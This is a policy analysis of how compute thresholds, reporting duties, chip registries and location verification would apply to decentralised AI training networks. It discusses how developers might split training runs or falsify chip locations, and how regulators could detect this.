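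No decentralised network has reached that threshold, but two have crossed the lower one for general-purpose models. The European Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Covenant-72B used almost five times that much compute and Consilience 40B almost three times. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B used less. The criterion is a rule of thumb, and a model that cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks falls outside the category however much compute it used. Consilience may be excluded for this reason because of its poor test score.

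Crossing the lower threshold takes surprisingly few home machines. The Commission's hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U,

where C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed achieved. For 1,000 gaming cards that run for 30 days at 30 per cent of their peak speed, this gives

1,000 × 2,592,000 × 1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

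So a thousand cards could train a model above the EU's lower threshold in a month, while a network would have needed about 600 times as many to meet the American speed threshold.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request. This documentation includes the compute used, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, *Training Compute Thresholds*). Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty if they release the model free of charge under a free licence and publish its parameters and certain other details. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A community project that releases its model on these terms can therefore avoid the only lower-tier requirement that covers compute. The exemption does not apply to models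 with systemic risk.

Even the notification for a model with systemic risk would reveal little about a network. The provider must state the compute to two significant figures and describe the method of estimation. For most language models it can use

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For Covenant-72B, with about 1.1 trillion tokens, that is

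6 × 72 × 10⁹ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent in estimates of training compute. A coordinator could make such an estimate without knowing who owns the machines or which country they are in. The law is therefore workable for decentralised training, but it does not help officials find the hardware.

### Who is the developer when many people contribute?

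Under the EU AI Act, the provider is the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. When a consortium has many individuals or organisations develop a model for it, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the consortium itself, depending on the case. For most current networks, the coordinator is a named start-up with a website. Contributing a graphics card or hosting the finished model on a website does not by itself make someone a provider.

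A coordinator outside the EU is treated no differently if it makes the model available there. However, "placing on the market" means supplying the model in the course of a commercial activity, which can include supplying it for free. A group of hobbyists might argue that its activity is not commercial. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

California's definition fits a network less well. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. No single contributor to a network would meet this definition. A coordinator that started the run and directed everyone's machines probably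 would, but a peer-to-peer network might have nobody who does.

A frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies. A community network is unlikely to earn that much, so even one that passed 10²⁶ operations would probably have only the lighter duties, which do not include reporting its compute or machines.

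New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written while the California and New York measures were still bills, describes both as aimed only at large developers of frontier models.

This gap in coverage is largely deliberate. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future and further legislation might then be needed. From 2027, a state agency must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

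### When would a network have to notify?

A European provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold or learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking their compute in case the run grows.

Erben and colleagues examined the timing in more detail in a study published by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which does not necessarily share their views. They identify six moments at which a developer learns more about the final total, from planning the infrastructure, 3 to 12 months ahead, to the end of training. Earlier notice gives regulators more time but rests on weaker estimates. They prefer the moment when the developer commits its resources, which their detailed timetable places between a few days and two weeks before training,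 but in their summary they recommend a first notice three to four weeks ahead.

A company that rents a cluster commits to a training run at an obvious point, while a volunteer network may never have such a point. Machines join and leave throughout the run, and the organisers cannot know in advance how much computing they will receive. But they choose the size of the model (P) and the amount of training data (D), which are the only inputs to the formula 6 × P × D. They can therefore usually tell at the start whether a completed run would exceed the threshold, even if they cannot tell when it will finish.

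Some networks may keep training the same model indefinitely. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers who work this way give notice once they commit to a plan that would cross the threshold within a set period. If a network relies on volunteers, someone would have to forecast how many will take part.

### Compute structuring

In finance, "structuring" means splitting a large payment into small ones that each stay below a reporting limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the term to training runs divided among several data centres or cloud companies.

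Rahman considers a government that requires reports of both large training runs and large clusters. A developer could use only clusters below the hardware threshold and not report the training run. Cluster reports are supposed to help officials find such a developer, but this structuring means there are no cluster reports for them to check.

A patient developer may not even need to split the run. A cluster exactly at the American threshold, working at 40 per cent of its peak speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in

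10²⁶ / (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. A cluster half as fast would take 58 days and would not have to report at all. Over two years, the longest run that Rahman considers, about 4 per cent of the threshold speed would be enough. The order's two thresholds therefore did not match. A developer could train a reportable model on a cluster far too small to report.

*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that structuring would be difficult in practice because a developer would have to find more than ten suppliers with enough capacity, and more as training runs grew. Avoiding detection would be even harder. Covenant-72B weakens this argument for smaller models, since dozens of participants shared the training, but the shortage of suppliers remains an obstacle for the largest models.

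Under EU law, if a developer creates a model by averaging or merging several sets of parameters, the Commission adds up the compute used to produce all of them. This covers the averaging in DiLoCo and similar methods, so when a training run is divided among participants, each participant's compute counts towards the same model's total.

The Commission's guidelines do leave two gaps. The first concerns data that a model generates for further training. The compute used to generate such data, including rejected examples, counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold unless the data are publicly accessible. In INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, generating the attempts took four-fifths of the compute. A network that trained in a similar way and published all its attempts might argue that this share did not count.

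The other opening arises when different groups train the same model in turn. The Commission normally treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose twelve independent groups start from Covenant-72B, and each adds 30 per cent to the total it inherits. The final model would have

4.8 × 10²³ × 1.3¹² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

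The model would be above the systemic-risk threshold, even though no group had added as much as a third. The Commission could still examine the case, and it would probably treat groups that worked to a common plan as one developer. Erben and colleagues offer a simpler rule for training that passes between providers, which adds later compute to the original and requires notification once the total is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

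### Proposals that would reach smaller hardware

A government could cover today's networks by lowering the thresholds. The American order set a lower threshold for one field, 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. A network the size of Covenant's could have exceeded that figure. For general models, a threshold low enough to cover a few decentralised projects would also cover a large number of ordinary developers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models above 10²³ FLOP.

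Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They also discuss a threshold that would stay at a tenth of the largest known training run. Either change would leave the networks further below the threshold. On China, the law-journal article reports only that discussions in policy circles suggest the country may be considering compute thresholds.

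Other American proposals concern cloud customers or exported chips rather than pooled home computers. They include a know-your-customer rule for cloud companies and the Chip Security Act, a bill on verifying where chips are.

A 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues, which Rahman calls the most restrictive in the literature, sets the limit for a single node at 16 H100-equivalents, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. That is roughly 6,300 times lower than the threshold in the American order. About 96 high-end gaming cards would reach it. A household with a few gaming PCs would remain well below the limit, but each Covenant participant would probably exceed it, because eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s. Even this limit might not stop structuring, since Rahman's simulations include training runs above most legal thresholds on nodes that stay within it, connected at 100 Mbit/s.

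## Who would have to file the report when no one runs the network?

Every machine in a network has an owner and a maker, even when the network has no coordinator, so a government can always find somebody to ask for a report. But owners and chip makers know little about the work a network does. Coordinators and marketplaces know more, but they may be abroad, and a pure peer-to-peer network has neither.

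| Possible filer | How many | What they would have to start collecting | If they are abroad | If they have no legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | A small number of companies | Verified identities of hosts and exact addresses of machines | A government can act only on their local business and payments | Unlikely, because a marketplace handles money |
| Coordinator | A few start-ups and volunteer projects | Verified hardware and location of every node | The same, but a free project may have no local business | The duty has to pass to someone else |
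| Owner | Hundreds in a small training network, tens of thousands in a large marketplace | Hours worked, and for which network | Only the owner's own country can easily enforce a duty | Does not arise, since a person or organisation owns each machine |
| Chip maker | A handful of large companies | Every buyer after the first | Officials can ask importers and shops instead | Does not arise |

Most of today's coordinators have a legal form. In mid-2025 Kryś and colleagues listed six prominent start-ups in decentralised AI, which together had raised about $145 million from investors.

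### The American plan to identify cloud customers

The closest the United States came to imposing a duty on such intermediaries was a plan for cloud companies. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The concern was hackers who rent American servers for an attack and abandon them before investigators arrive. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs by foreigners, and on 29 January 2024 the department proposed one rule to carry out both orders.

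The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computers on which customers can run software of their choice. According to *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, by Slack, Duffy and colleagues, providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to look into foreigners who controlled it or owned at least 25 per cent of it. The proposal would have required providers to keep the records for at least two years after an account closed and to certify their procedures to the department every year. Companies that resold cloud services would have had to run the same checks.

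A provider also had to file a report whenever it knew of a transaction with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department planned to publish the technical definition of such models separately. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000 and twice the transaction's value, and a wilful violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

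Whether a decentralised network would have come under this rule depends on what its customers can do. A marketplace that rents out gaming PCs to people who bring their own programs fits the definition well. A service that only answers questions with a fixed set of models probably does not, because its customers cannot install anything. A coordinator such as Pluralis, which gives volunteers its own training program to run, looks more like a customer than a provider because it receives computing power rather than selling it.

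A marketplace that clearly met the definition would still have had to identify only the people who rent machines, not their owners. The government would have learned who was behind some large training runs but would not have received a list of the machines.

Cloud companies already have much of the information about use, because they record chip-hours, chip types and network traffic for billing and fraud detection (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Under one proposal Ansari describes, providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. But each company sees only its own records, and no cloud company has billing records for people using their own machines.

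AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, one of the two orders the rule was based on. The other, from 2021, was unaffected, so the Commerce Department could still return to the part about identity checks. Because the rule that would have required cloud customers to be identified never took effect, Ansari goes too far in treating Biden's order as a working precedent for such checks.

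The department has since turned to licences. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule in force since 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026), the bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop customers from avoiding export restrictions by renting the chips in third countries.

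A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers to know whether it needs a licence. The rule therefore gives data centres some reason to check identities, but no general duty to report them. A gaming PC in a bedroom seems to fall outside the rule because it isn't a data centre. The rule might cover the rented servers used in several of the 2026 training runs, depending on what counts as significant and who the training was for.

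### The objection that there is no intermediary

The public could comment on the 2024 proposal until 29 April. Three business groups objected on the last day, all representing companies that would have had to pay for the checks.

The Blockchain Association (2024), a trade group of nearly 100 companies, asked the department to confirm that the rule did not cover people who help run a blockchain. Its letter concerned digital money and did not discuss AI training, but the same reasoning could apply to AI networks, since some use blockchains to coordinate work or pay participants.

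The association's main objection was that the rule assumes an intermediary who can collect, store and report identities. On a public blockchain, users deal with each other or with automatic programs, and no single participant can change the system to make it collect names. To comply, the participants would have to set up the kind of central body that the technology was designed to do without.

A related objection was that there are no accounts to check. The proposal defined an account as a "formal business relationship", but node operators mostly work independently and never deal with users. Some are private individuals, including people under 18, and the association argued that they cannot be expected to keep files on strangers.

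The association also warned about privacy. Anyone can read a public blockchain, and nobody can delete an entry. Entries show account codes instead of names, which makes it hard to tell who made a transaction. But once someone links a code to a name, all past and future transactions under that code can be attributed to that person. It compared this to publishing somebody's entire credit card history online.

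The objection about intermediaries applies better to Bitcoin than to most AI networks. Pluralis and Prime Intellect both decided which machines could join their runs, so they could also have asked who owned them. Even the organisers of the more open Covenant run could have required participants to register, though this would have made the run less open than advertised.

A marketplace that pays its hosts must also have some kind of account for them. The objection about accounts is much stronger for a peer-to-peer network where participants are paid automatically or not at all.

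The privacy objection holds for any network that pays through a public ledger, but the comparison with published credit card records is too strong, because a confidential report to a government does not put a name on the ledger. The report still lets the officials who receive it read a payment history that it did not contain, and if it leaks, the damage is permanent. A volunteer project that pays nothing creates no such history.

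Ordinary cloud companies are another possible filer, which the letter points to but does not propose. Many blockchain participants and some node operators in AI networks rent their machines from these companies, which know who pays the bill. A government could ask the companies to report those nodes, but that would leave out the machines in people's homes.

### Would identity checks work, and what would they cost?

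The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and cloud companies, argued that a duty to identify foreigners would require providers to identify every customer, because they cannot know that a customer is American without checking. It also said the definition was so vague that it might cover blog platforms and private-network services.

A coordinator would face the same difficulty with owners. If a law covered only machines in one country, the coordinator would have to find out where every machine was to know which ones to report.

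The two sides were far apart on cost. The department estimated 20 minutes and $39 for each identity check. The coalition cited a 2022 survey in which banks reported spending between $500 and $4,500 on each customer review, or about 13 to 115 times as much. A bank looking for money laundering probably has to do more than a marketplace that only needs a name and an address, so the bank figures are better read as an upper range. To see what they would mean for a marketplace the size of Salad, suppose that it had to check one owner for each of its 60,000 daily active machines:

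| Cost per check | Source of the figure | Cost for 60,000 owners |
|---|---|---|
| $39 | Commerce Department estimate | $2.3 million |
| $500 | Low end of the bank survey | $30 million |
| $4,500 | High end of the bank survey | $270 million |

Checks for the 330 contributed machines in the Pluralis-8B run would cost about $13,000 at the department's figure and $165,000 at the lower bank figure. A start-up could afford the first amount, but a group of hobbyists might not be able to. All these figures leave out repeat checks and the cost of keeping the records secure.

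The coalition also cited the president's advisory committee on telecommunications security, which studied the abuse of American servers in 2023. The committee concluded that identity checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce the abuse and could cause friction with allies.

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that criminals and state hackers lie about who they are, pay with prepaid cards or take over the accounts of real Americans. They also move fast, taking an average of 62 minutes in 2023 to get from the first computer they had broken into to others on the same network.

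This is good evidence about hacking but weaker evidence about AI training. A hacker may need one server for an hour, whereas the Pluralis-8B run needed dozens of machines for 40 days. A false name would have to hold up for much longer, and many participants would have to lie for the register to be badly wrong. Most volunteers have no reason to hide, but a developer who wants to avoid the law does, so a self-reported register would be less accurate for such developers than for other participants.

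Voci raised two further problems for networks with members in several countries. First, European privacy law can treat an internet address as personal data, so a coordinator required to report its European members to an American agency might break European law by doing so. Second, cloud companies, unlike banks, have no shared international standards for checking identities, and foreign providers generally do not check. Customers who dislike the checks can therefore go abroad. A coordinator can also move abroad more easily than a data centre can, because it may consist of a few programmers and some software.

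The Chamber preferred that the department drop the identity checks. Failing that, it wanted lighter duties for small firms and checks only on customers from countries of concern. Lighter duties would suit a community project, but they could leave a network made up entirely of small machines with no duty at all.

### A tax rule that picked the gateway

American tax officials have faced the same problem in decentralised finance, where people trade digital assets through automatic programs on a blockchain and no exchange holds their money. Ordinary brokers report their customers' sales to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In 2021 Congress widened the definition of a broker to cover digital assets, and in December 2024 the Treasury and the IRS issued a rule applying that definition to decentralised finance.

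The duty to report would have fallen on those who run the websites and apps through which users reach the trading programs, not on the people who maintain the blockchain. These operators would have had to identify their users and report the proceeds of those users' trades, starting with trades made in 2027.

Opponents replied that many of these operators never hold a customer's assets and have no need to know who the customer is. Congress repealed the rule before reporting began, and Trump signed the repeal in April 2025. The repeal procedure also bars an agency from issuing substantially the same rule again unless a new law permits it.

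An AI network has similar gateways, such as the website where volunteers sign up or the company that publishes the program they install. A law could require whoever runs the gateway to file the report. This would work as long as most people used the official version of the program. But if the program is open-source, others can publish their own copies, and then there may be several gateways or none that anyone controls.

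The repeal is better evidence about politics than about feasibility, because no operator ever filed a report under the rule. Nobody knows how complete the reports would have been or how many users would have moved to other websites. But Congress did reject the clearest American attempt to find someone to file reports in a decentralised system, and the objections resembled those a reporting duty on AI networks would meet.

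### Asking the owners

If a network has no company and no gateway, only the owners of the machines are left to file the report. They can report what hardware they have and where it is without collecting anything new. To report use, they would have to record when each machine worked for a network and for which one.

They could turn those hours into an upper limit on the computing done. A high-end gaming card that works for eight hours at full speed performs

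1.65 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 3,600 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

Covenant-72B took about 100,000 times as much, so an official cannot tell from one owner's figure whether the whole network is near a threshold. The official would need every owner's figure, and confirmation that the owners had worked on the same model.

A rule could instead require reports only from owners whose network exceeds a threshold, but those owners would need to know when it did. If the network had a coordinator, the coordinator could tell them, but it might as well file the report itself. Without a coordinator, owners would have to rely on what the software displayed, and they could break the law through no fault of their own when others joined and pushed the network over the threshold.

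A government can compel only owners within its jurisdiction to file, so if a network has members in 20 countries, complete records would require all 20 governments to have similar rules and share the results. Some owners are children, a point the Blockchain Association has made about blockchains. A teenager may install the program on a computer that a parent bought, and a law would have to specify which of them must file.

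*The Closing Window* (2026) suggests internet service providers as another source of information, since they could look for patterns of data transfer that indicate training across several sites. This would not depend on anyone in the network filing a report. However, providers would have to examine the traffic of many people who have nothing to do with AI, and skilled developers might still disguise their traffic.

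### Chip makers and chip registries

Chip makers are the easiest of the four to find. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. But a maker usually knows only its first customer. The chip in a gaming card may pass through a card manufacturer, a distributor and a shop before someone buys the card, and that person may later resell it.

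A chip registry would fill in the rest of that history. It is an official list of who holds which chips, similar to a register of cars:

1. The maker gives each chip a unique number and enters it in the list.
2. Every seller reports the number and the buyer when the chip changes hands.
3. The holder reports when the chip moves to another site.
4. Someone confirms when the chip is scrapped, so that it cannot remain in use under a false record.

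Auditors can then compare the list with sales records or visit a site and count the chips. The method works best when chips are expensive and go to few buyers. A registry might need to follow large shipments between companies to track data-centre chips, but it would need a report from each shop and private seller to track gaming cards. An unregistered card in a PC is also harder to notice than a car without a number plate, because nobody outside the house can see it.

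Even a complete registry would not show officials which cards belonged to a network. They would need a list from the coordinator, which again raises the question of who has to report when no one runs the network.

### A register that starts at 16 H100-equivalents

The most detailed plan for such a list is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI considers superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, a threat to human survival. The researchers propose a treaty led by the United States and China that would stop the development of superintelligence, and acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

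Under the treaty, each country would have 120 days to find all its computing clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and register them with an international body. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the links between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days, announce transfers of chips 14 days ahead, and count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Owners would report to their own government, which would check their reports against several years of sales records from chip and server makers.

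Beyond registration, the plan would require clusters above the limit to be in facilities that inspectors can monitor. A small company could still own its chips but might have to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

About 96 high-end gaming cards would reach the limit on speed, but the treaty also sets a limit on memory. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory on the chips, and a gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 GB. The number of cards needed to reach the memory limit is

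1,280 / 24 ≈ 53.

A building with 54 of these cards would therefore exceed the memory limit while still well below the speed limit. A home PC with one card has about 1 per cent of the permitted speed and 2 per cent of the permitted memory. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to leave hobbyists alone, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Some home hardware could still reach it. If the 16 processors in a SPAN cabinet were each as fast as an H100, the cabinet would be exactly at the speed limit, and more than 80 GB of memory per processor would put it over.

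The definition of a cluster matters more for decentralised networks than the numerical threshold. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links of more than 25 Gbit/s join them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". No home connection is fast enough to meet the link condition, but the last condition has no minimum speed. Read literally, it would make 54 gaming PCs in 54 homes one covered cluster if they worked on a shared task. The Pluralis-8B network, with about 60 contributed machines at a time, would probably have been over the limit.

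This would put a person with a single card under a strict treaty because of what 53 strangers do with their cards. The treaty's procedures would also be hard to apply. The register would be updated every 90 days, but the whole Pluralis-8B run fitted between two updates, and machines joined and left throughout. Training runs above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors physically present at the training facility. Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B all exceeded that threshold, but none was trained at a single facility that inspectors could visit. In practice, the treaty would probably ban such runs rather than register them.

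Scher and colleagues justify the limit by how long training would take. A run on 16 H100s working efficiently would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the level above which the treaty would prohibit training altogether. They also considered how hard the chips would be to find. Sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and sites with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect finding those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. They say the limit may have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, which would equal 48 gaming cards if measured by speed or 27 if measured by memory.

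Sites below such limits could together still exceed existing model thresholds, so Rahman also recommends in the 2026 MIRI study that limits for clusters count memory as well as speed. If that is not enough, governments could lower the size limit further, but *The Closing Window* warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. As the limit falls, it gets closer to the size of equipment used by small firms, university groups and eventually enthusiasts.

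Under the treaty, governments need only make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips above one H100-equivalent, or about six gaming cards. Scher and colleagues considered a register of all such chips and sales but left it out because they expect few chips to be unaccounted for once the larger clusters are registered. That expectation is plausible for data-centre chips but does not hold for gaming cards, most of which are in homes and would never have been in a registered cluster.

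### Should small machines be left out?

Some supporters of compute governance argued in 2024 that rules should exclude consumer hardware and small-scale computing. People use computers in almost every part of their lives, so monitoring them can expose private matters and give governments a dangerous amount of power. Large AI clusters are different because few organisations can afford them and officials can recognise them without looking at what ordinary people do. The same supporters estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of the advanced chips produced in 2022, so a rule for those chips would leave nearly all other hardware alone.

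These supporters foresaw that the line might not last. They thought it possible in principle to train models on many linked gaming cards, though not with the methods of the time. If this became practical, they thought governments might have to rely on tools other than control of computing power. One suggestion was to use the large, well-supervised clusters to develop defences against threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases before anyone could produce those threats on small machines.

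Pluralis-8B has since weakened the technical assumption, but the privacy argument still holds and becomes stronger as a reporting rule covers more homes. The case for an exemption therefore depends on how dangerous a model such networks can produce.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that "AI" is a misleading name for a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. In *It's Just Distributed Computing*, Mueller traces simple forms of AI back to the 1950s and argues that large machine-learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and raised the same public concerns. Mueller concludes that nobody can draw a clear line between governing AI and governing computing in general, and that attempts to do so tend to be unworkable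 or to require an extraordinary concentration of power.

Scher and colleagues partly agree with Mueller about the hardware. They write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they count the speed of any chips that could train or run AI. They distinguish by scale instead, which answers Mueller well for a data centre with 100,000 chips, since that is clearly not a household.

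It works less well for a decentralised network, which combines many machines that are each too small to matter. The same gaming card can run a game in the afternoon and train a model at night, and its serial number and address are the same in both cases. A government therefore needs to know how the card is being used, which a coordinator can report if there is one. Without a coordinator, the government would have to collect that information from the owners or monitor their machines, and Mueller's warning would then apply in full.

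## Can a machine's reported location be checked?

An official can check roughly where a chip is by timing its response to a signal from a server at a known location. In field tests in 2026, this method placed two rented data-centre chips within 44 km and 270 km of their stated sites. That is usually accurate enough to confirm the country but far too coarse to confirm a street address. The method works less well for gaming PCs on home connections.

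### What each method proves

An owner can report a machine's location down to the street address, but the report doesn't prove that the machine is there. Owners are more likely to lie when they can make money by it, as two networks that pay their members have found. io.net, a marketplace for GPU computing, rewards people for the hardware they connect. In 2024 some of them listed devices that did not exist or gave the wrong model. io.net responded with stricter logins and regular test computations that a fake device would fail. Helium pays people to host small radio stations for a wireless network, and each host declares where the station is. Some hosts kept several stations in one place and declared positions far apart to earn more. Helium already checked positions by having stations listen for their neighbours' signals, and it later excluded stations whose records were physically implausible.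 A law that applied only in some countries would give even some unpaid volunteers a reason to lie about location.

A coordinator can see the internet address of each node and look it up in a database that links addresses to places. An owner can defeat this with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes the traffic through a computer somewhere else, so that the coordinator sees that computer's address. Maps of cryptocurrency mining drawn from internet addresses have the same weakness. Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, cite an attack on location methods of this general kind that cost less than $120. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.)

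In satellite positioning, such as GPS, a receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals, to an accuracy of between 3 and 100 m, and reports it. But civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and a cheat can imitate them with about $200 of equipment. Brass and Aarne describe an experiment in which University of Texas researchers used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Buildings also block the signals. A later document with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the 2024 proposal and on interviews with seven professors. It suggests using Europe's Galileo satellites, whose signals a receiver can authenticate, as a supplement near borders, though owners would have to install antennas.

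Inspectors can visit a site and compare the chips' serial numbers with a record of which chips should be there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates this method as highly effective but costly, and notes that the record must be reliable. Inspectors can still be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly smuggling servers to China. The indictment alleges that the group set up non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers for inspectors to find, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Video tours are cheaper, but the owner can stage them or generate the footage with AI. Another option is to ask owners at short notice to send back a randomly chosen chip.

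Inspectors could not visit every home in a large network, but a random sample would give them a fair idea of how accurate the register was. If 5 per cent of its entries were false, 59 visits would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05. Inspectors would miss any false entries outside the sample, and they would need a legal right to enter people's homes.

| Method | What it proves | Precision | Whom or what an official must trust |
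|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's statement | That the owner made the claim | Up to a street address | The owner |
| Internet address | Where the connection appears to come from | Rough | The owner, not to use a VPN, and the database |
| Satellite positioning | What position the receiver reported | About 3–100 m | The owner, not to imitate the satellites |
| Inspection | That the machine was there on the day | The exact room | The inspector and the list of serial numbers |
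| Timed signal | That the chip is within a certain distance of a server | About 10–1,000 km | The chip's secret key and the servers |

### How timed signals work

The method needs a set of servers at known places, which researchers call landmarks. A check goes like this:

1. A server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it.
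3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against a certificate that the maker issued for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.
5. Other servers repeat the check. The chip must be somewhere within the maximum distance of every one of them.

Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the distance d in kilometres is at most

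d = 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t.

A round trip of 1 millisecond means the chip is within 100 km of the server, and one of 10 milliseconds means it is within 1,000 km. Brief network congestion can lengthen the round trip, so each server repeats the measurement, typically 20 times, and uses the shortest result.

Brass and Aarne give an example with real network timings and a server in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds to get there, so a chip in Tokyo must be within

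4.665 × 200 = 933 km

of Osaka, which in practice rules out China. If someone resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the time rises to 24.24 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km. This does not prove that the chip is in China, but officials can no longer rule it out and have a reason to investigate.

### Why the chip can look farther away but not nearer

An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back, sending it by a roundabout route or using a VPN, which increases the chip's maximum possible distance. The owner cannot make the reply travel faster than light, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply provides very little evidence of its location, because the chip may be far away or just have a poor connection.

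Officials cannot directly prove that a chip is outside a forbidden country, so a rule would have to ask the owner to prove that it is somewhere else and treat a slow reply as a failure to prove it. The method is weakest near borders. Gdańsk in Poland and Kaliningrad in Russia are about 100 km apart, so an owner who registered a chip in Gdańsk but ran it in Kaliningrad would need to explain only a small delay.

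The signature prevents another computer from answering for the chip. Suppose a chip registered in Tokyo is really in Shanghai, and the owner leaves a computer in Tokyo to reply to the server in Osaka. That computer does not have the chip's key, so it has to forward each random number to Shanghai and wait for the signed answer. The time the server measures includes this detour, so the chip looks at least as far away as it is.

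This protection fails if the owner can copy the key out of the chip, because the computer in Tokyo can then sign the replies itself. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip, which an owner always has, may be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by small hardware differences instead. Their method recognised up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

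A cheat could also use a radio or laser link, which could be faster than fibre because signals travel through air or space at about 300 km per millisecond. Officials could allow for this by using 300 instead of 200 in the formula, since no signal can travel faster than that. But this would increase every maximum distance by half, and Brass and Aarne found in trials with real timings that operators who report honestly might then be unable to prove a chip's location in more than half of cases.

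### From a maximum distance to a likely position

The maximum distance is often much larger than the real one, because internet traffic takes detours. Moscow and New York are about 7,500 km apart, but the data in one of Brass and Aarne's examples travelled 11,050 km between them, through Stockholm and Munich. A message from Seoul to Shanghai and back takes about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one from Seoul to Bratislava, which is nine times as far away. For 356 milliseconds, the formula gives a maximum distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement cannot rule out any location.

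The servers can improve the estimate by first measuring the delays between each other. The follow-up document recommends fitting a curve to these results so that about 95 per cent of the known distances fall below it. Using such estimates, researchers achieved an accuracy of about 100 km in Europe with 80 servers and similar accuracy in the United States with 450. Where servers are very close together, some methods have a median error below 10 km.

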